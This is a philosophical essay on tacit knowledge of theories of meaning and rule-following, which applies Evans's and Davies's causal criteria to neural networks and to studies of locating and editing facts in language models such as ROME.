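The central requirement is that when several derivations share an axiom, one internal state, a causal common factor, must help to produce all the corresponding judgements. A speaker's tacit knowledge consists in having such states, and what an investigator observes about her is only evidence that she has them. This partly meets Quine's request for clearer criteria, because it gives content to the claim that one of two equivalent theories is in a speaker's head, whether or not anyone can check.

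Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, point out that Quine can be read as asking either how there could be evidence for one equivalent grammar over another or whether there is any. They imagine a world in which people under hypnosis immediately write down a particular grammar. This shows that such evidence is possible, but not that we have any. Evans's tiny language likewise shows what the evidence would look like, but we have to study English speakers to learn the facts about them.

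### Loss, learning and revision

The 100 sentences can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. If a speaker tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory and loses the state for "Harry", she stops understanding the ten sentences in Harry's row. If she loses the state for "is happy", she stops understanding the ten in that column. If she loses both states, she stops understanding 19 sentences, since "Harry is happy" is in both the row and the column. If she loses the states for two names and one predicate, eight rows and nine columns remain, so she still understands 72 sentences. A speaker with a list loses one sentence for each entry that disappears.

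Learning follows the same pattern. When the speaker with a state for each word learns an eleventh name, she can understand ten new sentences at once. If she also learns an eleventh predicate, the language grows from 100 sentences to 121, and her two new states let her understand all 21 new ones. The speaker with a list has to learn each of the 21 separately.

Revision means changing what one already takes a word to mean. Suppose both speakers discover that "Harry" refers to a different man than they thought. The speaker with a single state for "Harry" can correct their understanding of ten sentences by changing that state, but the speaker with a list could correct "Harry is happy" and still misunderstand "Harry is sad".

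| Change | Speaker with a 100-entry list | Speaker with 20 word states |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one entry or state | loses 1 sentence | loses 10 sentences |
| Damage to one name and one predicate | has no such states to lose | loses 19 sentences |
| An eleventh name | needs 10 new entries | needs 1 new state |
| An eleventh name and an eleventh predicate | needs 21 new entries | needs 2 new states |
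| A name changes its reference | needs 10 corrections | needs 1 correction |

Evans mentions the evidence from learning and loss. Johnson and Lepore point to another kind of evidence in his paper, the structure people perceive in a sentence when they hear it. Evans thought a full neurophysiological explanation of understanding would be decisive. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because scientists would choose between neurophysiological theories partly by how well they explained what speakers learn and lose. Wright also observes that philosophers who build theories of meaning have relied mostly on intuitions about what sentences mean, and hardly at all on data about learning or loss.

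If damage struck ten entries of a list at random, the chance that all ten would be in the same row or column is about one in 866 billion. So if a speaker lost exactly the ten sentences containing "Harry", the cause was almost certainly not random damage to a list. But damage to a list need not be random, and Davies used this possibility to construct a counterexample to his own first definition.

### A list kept alive by nutrients

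Davies imagines a speaker whose brain has 100 compartments. Each compartment holds an explicit statement of the meaning of one sentence, so she seems to know only the 100-axiom theory. The compartments happen to form a square grid, with sentences that share a name in the same row and sentences that share a predicate in the same column. Each compartment needs two kinds of nutrient to keep its contents, one flowing along the rows and the other along the columns.

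Blocking the nutrient in Harry's row makes the speaker forget the ten sentences containing "Harry", and blocking it in the "is happy" column makes her forget the ten containing "is happy". If both are blocked, she forgets 19. She therefore loses sentences exactly as someone with 20 word states would, although no state in her brain holds the meaning of a word.

She also appears to satisfy the definition. Her understanding of "Harry is sad" depends on open channels in Harry's row and the "is sad" column, and her understanding of "John is happy" depends on those in John's row and the "is happy" column. Since Harry's row and the "is happy" column are both open, she also understands "Harry is happy".

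Every causal explanation takes some conditions for granted. A speaker with 20 word states also needs a lot of other working brain tissue, but nobody lists that tissue among the causes of a particular judgement. Someone might want to exclude the nutrient case on the grounds that open channels are not enough and the compartment for "Harry is happy" must also contain the right statement. They would have to explain why the contents of the compartments can't be a background condition too.

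Davies argues that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the compartments. If the compartment for "Harry is happy" contained a recipe for soup, the same two channels would keep the recipe in place. The causes of loss are common to a whole row, but they have nothing to do with what the sentences in that row mean. Davies concludes that the common cause must be sensitive to the stored information. He also requires that when the speaker revises her judgement about one sentence, the same internal states explain matching revisions to her judgements about the related ones. The speaker with the nutrients fails this second requirement, because rewriting one compartment leaves the other 99 unchanged.

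Evidence from learning would probably expose her as well. A new name would give her a new row of ten empty compartments, and nutrients alone would not fill them. She could keep up the imitation only if the right statements were already there and needed only nutrients. That is barely conceivable for an existing word, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for the name of a baby born yesterday.

A neural network can also imitate the 20-axiom theory in this way. Suppose it has 20 input units, one for each word, and 100 hidden units, one for each sentence. Each hidden unit adds the activations of its name unit and its predicate unit, subtracts one, and replaces a negative total with zero, so it is active only when both words are present. Its outgoing weights encode the meaning of its sentence. Disabling the input unit for "Harry" removes ten sentences, and also disabling the one for "is happy"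 brings the total to 19. The network is still a look-up table, since changing one hidden unit's outgoing weights changes only one answer. An experimenter who disabled only input units would easily mistake it for a network with a separate meaning for each word.

This network is unusually easy to interpret because each unit has a single function. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in his sense, but Budding argues that language models can.

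### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

Wright noticed that the theory he discusses has 21 axioms, but Evans requires only 20 states. The extra axiom, which Wright calls the compositional axiom, is about combining words. In the 20-axiom theory, each predicate axiom includes its own instructions for dealing with a name. In the 21-axiom theory, the axiom for "is bald" gives only the condition for a person to satisfy that predicate. The compositional axiom then covers every predicate, since it makes a sentence joining a name to a predicate true if and only if the person named satisfies the predicate.

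The 21-axiom theory could not derive the meaning of any sentence without its compositional axiom. On Evans's account, however, a speaker with the right dispositions for names and predicates already understands every combination of them, so a further disposition for the compositional axiom would add nothing. Wright concludes that Evans has not explained what it would be to tacitly know that axiom.

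The title of Davies's 1987 paper asks whether a 5% difference can matter, meaning the difference between a theory with 20 axioms and one with 21. His first definition cannot distinguish the two theories. Under either one, the axioms used to derive some sentences are enough to derive another whenever its name and its predicate both appear in those sentences. The compositional axiom in the 21-axiom theory doesn't change this, because every derivation in that theory uses it.

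Evidence from loss of understanding is not much better. A speaker who lost a separate state for combination would stop understanding all 100 sentences, but so would a speaker whose ten predicate states all failed together, or one whose whole grid of compartments lost its blood supply.

A change in the language can distinguish the two speakers. Suppose that joining a name to a predicate comes to mean that the person *used to be* as the predicate describes, so that "John is bald" means that John used to be bald, and the other 99 sentences change in the same way. A speaker with 21 states needs to change only the state for combination, while a speaker with 20 has to change all ten predicate states.

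An investigator could teach both speakers the new usage with examples that all contain "is bald", and then test them on "Harry is happy". The speaker with 21 states can extend the new usage to this sentence without further change, while the speaker with 20 would extend it only to other sentences about baldness. The test could miss this difference, because the speaker with 21 states might assume that only "is bald" had changed its meaning and so respond like the other speaker. But if a speaker does extend the change to words that the lesson left out, this is evidence of a common state for combining words, to which the twenty-first axiom could correspond.

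### A counterexample to revision

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) doubts that revision solves the underlying problem. Revision links the theory to the causes more tightly than loss does, but the earlier definition was also supposed to link them. A version of the nutrient story may apply to revision too, and Davies has not fully explained what makes a causal process informational rather than merely causal.

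Such a story is easy to construct. Suppose each of the 100 compartments stores a person and a property, such as Harry and happiness. Whenever the person in one compartment changes, a mechanism copies the new person into the other nine compartments in that row, and it does the same for properties along the columns. If the speaker learns that "Harry" refers to someone else, the correction spreads to all ten sentences containing "Harry", just as it would if she had a single state for the name. But when she hears one of these sentences, her judgement still comes from that sentence's own compartment.

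Davies could reply that this speaker does tacitly know the 20-axiom theory. Unlike the nutrients, the copying mechanism responds to the contents of the compartments, so perhaps the ten linked copies amount to one state in ten places. That seems a reasonable description, but whether it fits depends on what one wants to explain. One state for each word explains why her judgements stay consistent when she learns something new. But the copying mechanism is idle at the moment she makes a particular judgement, so if one wants to explain what produces her judgements at that moment, there are 100 separate causes.

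Revision therefore seems better treated as strong evidence for a causal common factor than as part of its definition. An investigator with access to the compartments could switch off the copying mechanism, change one copy of "Harry", and see whether the other nine judgements change. Researchers can test a network in a similar way by moving an activation from the run on one input into the run on another.

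### Whether a rule can be a cause

Rules are abstract, like numbers, so it is hard to see how one could cause anyone to say something. Johnson and Lepore borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alexander George. When Billie becomes joyful because he expects Santa Claus, Santa Claus does not cause his joy, and a grammar likewise cannot cause speech.

But Billie's expectation can cause his joy. Johnson and Lepore similarly distinguish a grammar from the mental state of knowing it and from the physical state that realises this mental state. Both states can be part of a causal chain, but the grammar cannot. Johnson and Lepore add that a correct theory of the grammar leaves open how the speaker represents it, and that a correct theory of the mental state leaves open what the brain is like.

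We still need to explain what makes a state correspond to one rule and not another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* sets out an argument that the link is knowledge. A chess player moves a bishop diagonally because of a rule, and the rule can be among the causes only because the player knows it or somehow has it in mind. If knowledge were the only possible link, nothing could be guided by a rule without knowing it.

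Evans and Davies hold that a speaker's internal state corresponds to the axiom for "Harry" because it helps cause the judgements whose derivations use that axiom and is sensitive to what those judgements have in common. The speaker doesn't need to have the concept of reference, or anything in their head that resembles a written axiom.

Wright suggests a looser connection. A theorist could write a program that takes what a homing pigeon senses and gives a direction to fly in, and then investigate how the pigeon embodies it. The pigeon need not know the program, and in Wright's view each part of the program need not match one physical state. This would make it easier to say that a rule guides a complicated system. But the match between axioms and states was what distinguished a 20-axiom speaker from a 100-axiom one. Without it, some other feature of the pigeon would have to determine which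 of several equivalent programs it embodies. Wright accepts that philosophers urgently need to clarify what it is for a system to "embody" information.

### Syntax or meaning

Wright also questions whether the evidence favours a theory of *meaning*. Suppose a speaker loses all ten sentences containing "John" together. A theorist could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that some single neurophysiological state is involved in understanding every sentence with "John" in it. This would explain the pattern of loss by linking a word to a brain state, without referring to the man John. The common cause might track only syntax, the form of the words and how they combine.

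The hundred-unit network shows why this objection is serious. Its input unit for "Harry" is a common cause of ten answers, but that unit only registers that the word is present. The meanings are in the outgoing weights of the hidden units.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's reply that if a theory counts as satisfactory only when it gives the right meanings for sentences, then it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. This seems right about what to call the theory, but it does not show that the speaker's state for "John" has anything to do with John.

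A better reply appeals to revision. When "John" comes to refer to someone else, all ten meanings change in the same way, with the new person replacing John. To predict this, the theorist has to add to the list what the shared state contributes to each meaning, not just that one state is involved in all ten sentences. That addition is very like an axiom for "John".

Wright still has a point, though, because different axioms can describe the same contribution. One 20-axiom theory assigns John to the name "John". Another assigns the name the set of all John's properties, and counts "John is bald" as true if baldness is in the set. Both theories have one axiom for each word and use it in the same derivations, so they predict the same patterns of loss, learning and revision. These patterns can show that a speaker has a state for "John" that contributes to the meanings of ten sentences, without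 showing whether the state concerns reference to a man or a set of properties.

### Whether the state is knowledge

Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from ordinary knowledge and belief. He thought a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". Wright illustrates this with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes a food is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from her children or serve it to an enemy, depending on what she wants. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it has a belief adds nothing to a description of its habit. The state for "John" is like the rat's habit because it only helps the speaker use and understand sentences containing "John".

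According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies (1989) lists three ways tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. The speaker is not conscious of it, may only tacitly have the concepts it involves, and cannot combine it with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions.

Johnson and Lepore give an example of this last difference, drawing on Stephen Stich's work. Suppose a speaker tacitly knows that certain noun phrases obey rule R, and a theorist convinces her that she will receive a million dollars if they do. She does not conclude that she will get the money, although she would if she had learned rule R from a textbook.

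*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and denies that the state is any form of knowledge, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons, justifications or concepts. Evidence that selects one theory over its equivalents does not create such a connection. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "knowledge". Chomsky introduced the verb "cognize" for a speaker's relation to a grammar, and Johnson and Lepore mention Colin McGinn's suggestion that tacit knowledge is no more a kind of knowledge than counterfeit money is a kind of money.

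The objection does not affect the causal claim, which requires only that a state have the right effects. A speaker who could not collect the million dollars may still have a single state that causes her to understand ten sentences. Rule R would then guide her, though not in Quine's strict sense.

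## Whether a distributed network can be guided by a rule

Davies developed his account of tacit knowledge partly with neural networks in mind. He concluded that networks with distributed representations do not have such knowledge, because of the way they encode their inputs. Trained networks otherwise look like promising candidates, since the account requires a certain pattern of causes and not a written axiom. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their view, a system follows a rule only if it stores a representation of the rule, which a standard network does not do.

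### A different pattern in every context

Budding takes the conditions for tacit knowledge from a 1990 paper by Davies. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. When several pairs of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism, the causal common factor, must help produce all of those outputs. The inputs in those pairs must also share a physical property that makes the system send them through that mechanism. Davies calls this property syntactic, although it need not involve grammar.

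Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin. Whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower, the same unit or pattern of activation should appear at the input. That unit or pattern should then engage a single mechanism that makes the network output "Paris".

A network with one input unit for each word meets this last condition easily. In a distributed representation, however, each item is a pattern over many units, each unit helps represent many items, and the pattern for an item may change with its context. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who defended such networks in the 1980s, illustrated this by describing how one could look for the pattern for "coffee" by subtracting the pattern for "can without coffee" from the pattern for "can with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, quote his remark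 that using a tree or a man instead of the can would give quite a different result.

Suppose a network has units for hot liquid, brown granules, burnt smell, china and metal. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves hot liquid and burnt smell. Subtracting the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee leaves brown granules and burnt smell. The two results share only the unit for burnt smell, which burnt toast also activates, so no unit is active whenever coffee is present and only then.

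Davies argued that if a network's inputs about coffee share no property, nothing ensures that they all engage the same mechanism. In 1989 he allowed that one might still credit such a network with tacit knowledge of a structured theory, but at best approximately.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because different inputs can still produce the same state deeper in the network. A hidden unit could sum the activations for hot liquid, brown granules and burnt smell, subtract one, and replace a negative total with zero. Its activation would be 1 for both coffee patterns and 0 for burnt toast, so everything the network does with coffee could pass through it. It would also respond to hot water with brown sugar in it, which is perhaps the kind of approximation Davies had in mind. But the variety of a network's input patterns doesn't show whether it contains such a unit, or a pattern that does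 the same job. That depends on its later layers.

### Rule-following as matching

Hahn and Chater wanted to distinguish thinking that uses rules from thinking that relies on similarity. Someone who meets a large, brown, furry animal that barks and has teeth might apply the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", or they might remember a similar animal that was a dog. Either way, they match a description of the new animal against something stored.

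An animal either satisfies the rule's condition or does not, and the condition leaves out details such as size and colour. A remembered animal is as detailed as the new one and can resemble it more or less closely. Hahn and Chater therefore define applying a rule as a strict match to something more abstract than the new item. A strict match to something equally detailed gives only a memory bank, which cannot handle new cases. The distinction depends on how a system uses what it has stored, because the same sentence can serve both purposes. "Monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when someone meets a monkey, and as a basis for comparison when they guess that gorillas like bananas too.

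Any regular behaviour fits some rule, so Hahn and Chater think that calling a system rule-based means nothing unless the system stores a representation of the rule that affects what it does. The planets fit Newton's laws without storing them, whereas explaining why a motorist stops at a red light involves what the motorist knows about traffic regulations. Hahn and Chater treat similarity in the same way, since similar rocks make similar splashes even though the water does not compare the rocks.

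Hahn and Chater classify standard networks with the planets and the water. These networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how to change the weights during training. A trained network does not keep its past examples, so it cannot compare a new input with them. Hahn and Chater argue that nothing matches the weights against the input either, because the two together determine the activations. An investigator may extract rules from the network, for example with TREPAN, but this doesn't mean that the network follows them. By this standard, GPT-J forms nouns in "-ity" and "-ness" neither by rule nor by analogy.

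In an example from Hahn and Chater, the task is to label an imaginary creature a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. One system stores that rule and checks each creature against it. Another stores a typical builder and measures how closely each creature resembles it. A third is a network that adds the activations of its three input units and outputs "builder" if the total reaches 2. All three give the same labels, but Hahn and Chater call the first rule-based, the second similarity-based and the third neither.

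They add that such systems can differ in how they learn, how easy they are to modify, and how they behave when the input is noisy. These differences count against their verdict on the network. Of the eight possible combinations of features, four make a creature a builder. Raising the network's threshold from 2 to 3 changes the rule from "at least two" to "all three", which removes the three combinations with exactly two features. Unlike a planet, the network thus contains a number that corresponds to one part of the rule and affects every creature to which that part applies.

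Modern language models also weaken the claim that nothing in a network resembles matching. Hahn and Chater concede that multiplying an input by a set of weights and adding up the products can measure how similar the two are, if all inputs have the same overall size. They say networks trained by backpropagation generally don't meet this condition. But transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before each main stage of processing. Budding reports that Geva and colleagues found stages of a transformer that behave like memories and respond to recognisable patterns, such as texts about television series. These matches are a matter of degree, though, so Hahn and Chater would count them as similarity, not as the application of a rule.

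### What applies the rule

Even a system that stores its rules needs something to apply them. Carroll's 1895 comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* illustrates this. Achilles writes down two premises from Euclid: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other.

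Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has him write this down as a further premise, and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise saying that the conclusion follows from the three he already has, and then another saying that it follows from those four. When the narrator returns some months later, the count of steps has reached a thousand and one. However many rules of inference Achilles writes down, at some point the Tortoise has to draw the conclusion instead of accepting another premise.

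The same is true of a production system, a kind of program that Hahn and Chater discuss. It stores if-then rules and carries out the "then" part of a rule whenever the current situation satisfies the "if" part. Logicians call that step modus ponens. The program doesn't represent modus ponens, because its designers built the step into how it runs. If they stored modus ponens as a rule, the program would need something else to apply it.

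Hahn and Chater accept that the program does not follow modus ponens, "any more than the planets implement Newtonian mechanics". Carroll's regress therefore does not contradict their definition, but it shows that every system that follows rules in their sense depends on processes it does not represent. If those processes were no more rule-guided than a planet's motion, it would be hard to say what distinguishes a program that reasons by modus ponens from one that merely gives the same answers.

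Davies and the philosopher Jerry Fodor allow that a processor can embody a rule without representing it. Fodor and Pylyshyn, though critics of neural networks, say that even a traditional computer need not contain an explicit copy of its program, since its designers can wire the program into the machine. But the computer does have to represent explicitly the data on which the program operates.

*Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* (Aizawa, 1994) distinguishes being governed by a rule from merely fitting a description and from having an explicit rule, which a machine would represent in its data. Aizawa's example is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape in this example holds only rows of 1s, which stand for numbers. The instructions that govern what the machine does with these numbers are not on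 the tape, so the machine is governed by rules that its data do not represent.

Hahn and Chater worry that if built-in procedures count as guidance by a rule, the distinction between following a rule and fitting one disappears. But damage to the part of a production system that carries out modus ponens would stop all its if-then inferences while leaving every stored rule intact. That is evidence of a causal common factor, which a program that looked up each conclusion separately would not have. Davies can also deny that the planets are guided by a rule, because their positions and velocities do not represent anything.

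Hahn and Chater describe a real condition, but it is stronger than guidance and weaker than Quine's strict sense, so a rule can guide a system without meeting it. Terminology varies in this debate. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, a dissertation, argues that networks can have explicit rules but cannot implement tacit ones.

### Networks and look-up tables

In 1998 the philosopher Jürgen Schröder raised a different difficulty for Davies. He found it counterintuitive that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, on the grounds that neither has one mechanism for each pattern of meaning.

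A network with two input units and one output shows why. It multiplies the first activation by 3 and the second by 1, then adds the products. In this example, the pattern (1, 1) stands for the Eiffel Tower and (1, −1) for the Brandenburg Gate. An output closest to 2 means "Berlin", closest to 4 means "Paris", and closest to 6 means "Rome". The network outputs 3 + 1 = 4 for the tower and 3 − 1 = 2 for the gate, so both answers are right.

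Each weight affects the answers for both landmarks. If the weight of 3 is changed to 4, the outputs become 5 and 3, and both answers are wrong. Unlike a look-up table, the network has an output for patterns it was not trained on, such as (1, 0.8). But it contains no mechanism that corresponds to the fact about the tower alone, so it gets the same result as the table under Davies's criterion.

Fodor and Pylyshyn deliberately make a similar comparison, saying that networks treat representations as a list. In the networks they have in mind, one unit might stand for "P and Q" and another for "P and Q and R", with no structural relation between them. Such a network could infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two or four people going there, but not from one about three. They argue that human minds don't have gaps like this. They grant that someone could choose to build only networks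 without such gaps, but ask what mechanism would ensure it.

Their example has a separate unit for each statement, so it does not apply directly to distributed networks. Training also partly answers their question, because a network with too few weights to store every case separately has to treat many cases alike. The answer is incomplete because some of the networks McCoy and colleagues tested handled most subject-object swaps but hardly any passives.

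Schröder proposed a modified definition of causal systematicity and connected it to the idea that one physical basis can give a thing several dispositions. The molecular structure of a glass makes it ring when someone taps it and break when someone drops it. Similarly, one set of weights could give a network the dispositions that go with several rules, without a separate part for each rule. He also thought that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having effects of its own.

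This helps to explain how a distributed network differs from a table, but it is less useful for Quine's problem. If a network's weights give it the dispositions described by one rule, they also give it those described by every extensionally equivalent rule. If a rule can be real without having effects, something other than effects must determine which of the equivalent rules is real. Even if a rule without effects is real, it does not guide the network.

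### Nearness in place of identity

Budding keeps Davies's demand for a causal common factor but relaxes the condition on inputs. A language model first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in a space with many dimensions. Training tends to put words with similar meanings close together. Budding argues that inputs with similar meanings don't need to share an identical property, as long as they are close enough for the network to process them by the same mechanism.

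This concession may be unnecessary for repeated uses of one word in a language model. In a standard transformer, the initial embedding of "coffee" is the same in every sentence, although some models add a code for the word's position. The pattern varies in later layers, as the model combines the word with its context. Nearness therefore matters mainly for those later patterns, and for different words or sentences that have the same meaning.

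Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected to a version of this idea in which a word's patterns in different contexts have only a family resemblance. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference depends on "slower than" standing for the same relation in both premises. If the two relations are merely similar, something has to guarantee that the conclusion still follows. Transitivity is not enough. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" don't imply anything about how turtles compare with Ferraris.

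The objection is strong against the idea that similar patterns have similar meanings, but Budding's claim is about causes, and slightly different patterns can have exactly the same effect. In the small network, both (1, 1) and (1, 0.8) produce "Paris".

The distances between embeddings also do not show which neighbouring words the network treats alike and which it treats differently. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "Paris" and "Berlin", tend to have embeddings that are close together, but a model that sent both through the same mechanism with the same result would confuse the two capitals. Nearness at the input makes a causal common factor possible, but evidence that there is one has to come from inside the network.

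### How to edit a fact

Budding finds this evidence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They wanted to know where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and whether they could change a stored fact.

A transformer consists of a stack of blocks, each with two stages. The attention stage brings in information from earlier words. The second stage, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes the result separately for each word. Each stage adds its output to a running total, which passes up the stack.

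Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to locate a fact. They disrupted the activations for "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer predicted "Paris", then restored the original activations at one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Restoring the MLP activations in the middle layers had a large effect, especially at the last word of the subject, "Tower".

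They then treated such an MLP as a memory. Its final step multiplies a list of activations, the key, by a table of weights to produce another list, the value. The key identifies the Eiffel Tower, and the value carries what the model has learned about it. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights so that the same key produces a new value.

The small network works in the same way, except that its value is a single number. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the output for (1, 1) has to rise from 4 to 6. Adding 1 to each weight, which makes them 4 and 2, achieves this and leaves the output for (1, −1) at 2. Other inputs receive part of the change, depending on how much they overlap with the edited key. To calculate the share, multiply the new key by the edited key, entry by entry, and add the products. Then divide by the result of doing the same with the edited key and itself:

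share of the edit received = (k · k\*) / (k\* · k\*)

Here k\* is the edited key and k is any other key. For the pattern (1, 0.8), the share is 1.8 / 2, or 90%, so its output rises by 1.8.

| Input pattern | Share of the edit | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), Eiffel Tower | 100% | 4.0, Paris | 6.0, Rome |
| (1, 0.8), close variant | 90% | 3.8, Paris | 5.6, Rome |
| (1, 0.2), distant variant | 60% | 3.2, Paris | 4.4, Paris |
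| (1, −0.8), close to the gate | 10% | 2.2, Berlin | 2.4, Berlin |
| (1, −1), Brandenburg Gate | 0% | 2.0, Berlin | 2.0, Berlin |

ROME adds a correction based on the keys that ordinary text produces, to disturb other facts as little as possible. Nobody knows in advance which numbers in the new value will make the model output "Rome", so a search procedure adjusts them until it does.

In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. Meng and colleagues also tried prompts about other subjects for which the old answer was still correct. The old answer was more probable than the new one for 75.4% of these prompts after the edits, compared with 78.1% before. Budding describes another example, in which a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Berlin mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

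Budding argues that we would expect this from a causal common factor, but not from a list of separately memorised sentences. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and notes that a network that was systematic for every input would need perfect generalisation and perfect specificity.

However, the paraphrases are limited evidence of a state for the fact itself, because they usually contain the same name. A model could have one state that the words "Eiffel Tower" activate, and an edit to that state would affect any sentence containing those words. This resembles Wright's objection that a common cause might track only the form of a word. The evidence would be stronger if the edit also changed answers about "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair".

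### Whether the location matters

ROME was supposed to work because causal tracing had found where the model stored the fact. If a fact is stored in one layer, editing that layer should work better than editing others. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by editing different layers and comparing the results with those of causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would replace a stored fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, tracing did help to predict success, but knowing which layer had been edited helped far more. Many earlier studies had confirmed a supposed location by editing it and observing the expected change. Hase and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the location is necessary for the behaviour, or whether another would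 have been better to edit.

This can happen partly because each layer adds to the running total. If one layer adds information that favours "Paris", a different layer can add enough in favour of "Rome" to outweigh it. The search for a new value is a search for such a contribution. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited layer *can* determine the answer, but that layer may have played little part in the original answer.

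*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the doubt beyond facts. Earlier work had made a language model more truthful by changing the activations of selected attention heads, small components of the attention stage. The 2025 study searched for the best possible edit at a given set of heads and found that editing randomly chosen heads could work as well as adjusting the entire model. It concludes that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

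Budding discusses the results of Hase and colleagues and suggests that a causal common factor might be spread over several layers, some of which may do similar work. This is a fair reply, since Davies's definition doesn't require a common factor to be in one place. But it makes the claim that a model has a common factor harder to test. If a fact may be spread over many layers and edits to most of them succeed, success at one layer is weak evidence that the model has a single state for the fact. An investigator would also have to show that the state was already producing the answers before the edit.

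### Whether an edit reaches implied facts

Davies's revision test checks whether changing one judgement brings matching changes in related ones. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) devised a similar test for language models in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. A new fact usually implies others, so a model that learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also treat Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They assembled 5,000 edits with questions about such consequences and found that prominent editing methods, including ROME, failed to change the models' answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed weights.

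The paraphrase results had suggested one state for each fact, so this is a setback for Budding's argument. How serious it is depends on which theory someone attributes to the model. In one theory, the model has separate entries for the tower's city and its country. In the other, it has entries that put the tower in Paris and Paris in France, and it works out the tower's country from these. The two theories predict the same answers before the edit. After an edit that moves the tower to Rome, the first predicts that the model will still answer "France" when asked for the country, and the second predicts "Italy".

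If the model still answers "France", this counts against the second theory, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a common state for questions about the tower's *city*. Davies himself held that people cannot freely combine tacit knowledge with their other beliefs. The edit may also have caused the failure. If it only outweighed the original state at the last moment, without altering it, that state could still produce "France" by another route. This is more plausible because the models can work out at least some of the consequences when the new fact is stated in the prompt instead.

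Later results suggest that edits are often superficial. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on realistic questions, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. The earlier figure was higher mainly because those tests supplied the correct answer so far at each step and checked only the model's next word. In ordinary use, a model continues from its own words, so an early mistake affects the rest of the answer.

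*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that leading editing methods fail even on simple negated questions. It argues that searching for a small change that yields the desired answer favours shortcuts. An edit might link "Eiffel Tower" to "Rome" so directly that the model outputs "Rome" even when asked where the tower is *not*. This link is a kind of causal common factor, because it affects many sentences about the tower. But the editor put it there, and its effects do not match those of a belief that the tower is in Rome. It reveals little about how the model originally produced "Paris".

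The editing experiments support a limited version of Budding's conclusion. They count against these models storing each sentence separately, since an edit made with one sentence usually affects others about the same subject. They do not show that the models have one state for each fact, still less that the models derive some facts from others, as one could with a structured theory.

### Guidance by degrees

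Hahn and Chater's criterion leaves little room for degrees of rule guidance, since an input either satisfies a rule's condition or does not. Davies's concession about approximate tacit knowledge and Budding's acceptance of imperfect scores leave more room. But an imperfect score can have different causes. Budding mentions that some edits may miss the common factor, and that common factors may not have sharp boundaries in a network whose units each take part in several processes.

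Suppose editing one state in a network changes its answers to 90 out of 100 questions about the Eiffel Tower. The network may produce those 90 answers from that state and the other ten from separate memories. Or the state may contribute to all 100 answers, but other influences outweigh it in ten cases. The edit changes 90% of the answers either way, so that figure doesn't show whether the state influences the other ten. A stronger edit could show this, because it should eventually change those ten answers if the state contributes to them, but not if they come from separate memories.

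So it makes sense to speak of degrees of guidance, provided it is clear whether the degree refers to how many outputs a state helps to produce or how much it contributes to each. Neither kind requires the rule to hold without exception. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, whose view Aizawa criticises, thought that psychological rules always have exceptions. For example, a person who wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator will usually go and get it, but not if she is on a diet or would miss an interesting conversation. Horgan and Tienson argued that no list of such exceptions could be complete, and hoped networks could show how a mind might work without exact rules.

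Aizawa replies that a network does obey exact rules, because each unit's activation follows precisely from its inputs and weights. Once someone specifies which patterns of activation represent what, the rules for the units also determine rules about the representations. Horgan and Tienson respond that many different patterns can represent the same thing. Two patterns for "coffee" might lead to different outputs, so knowing only that the network represents coffee would not be enough to predict what it does next. Aizawa doesn't think this defeats the argument. But an exact rule covering every case might have to list each pattern with its result, and Horgan and Tienson do not count such a list as a set of rules in the relevant sense. So although the units obey exact rules, there may be no short, exact rule about coffee or the Eiffel Tower.

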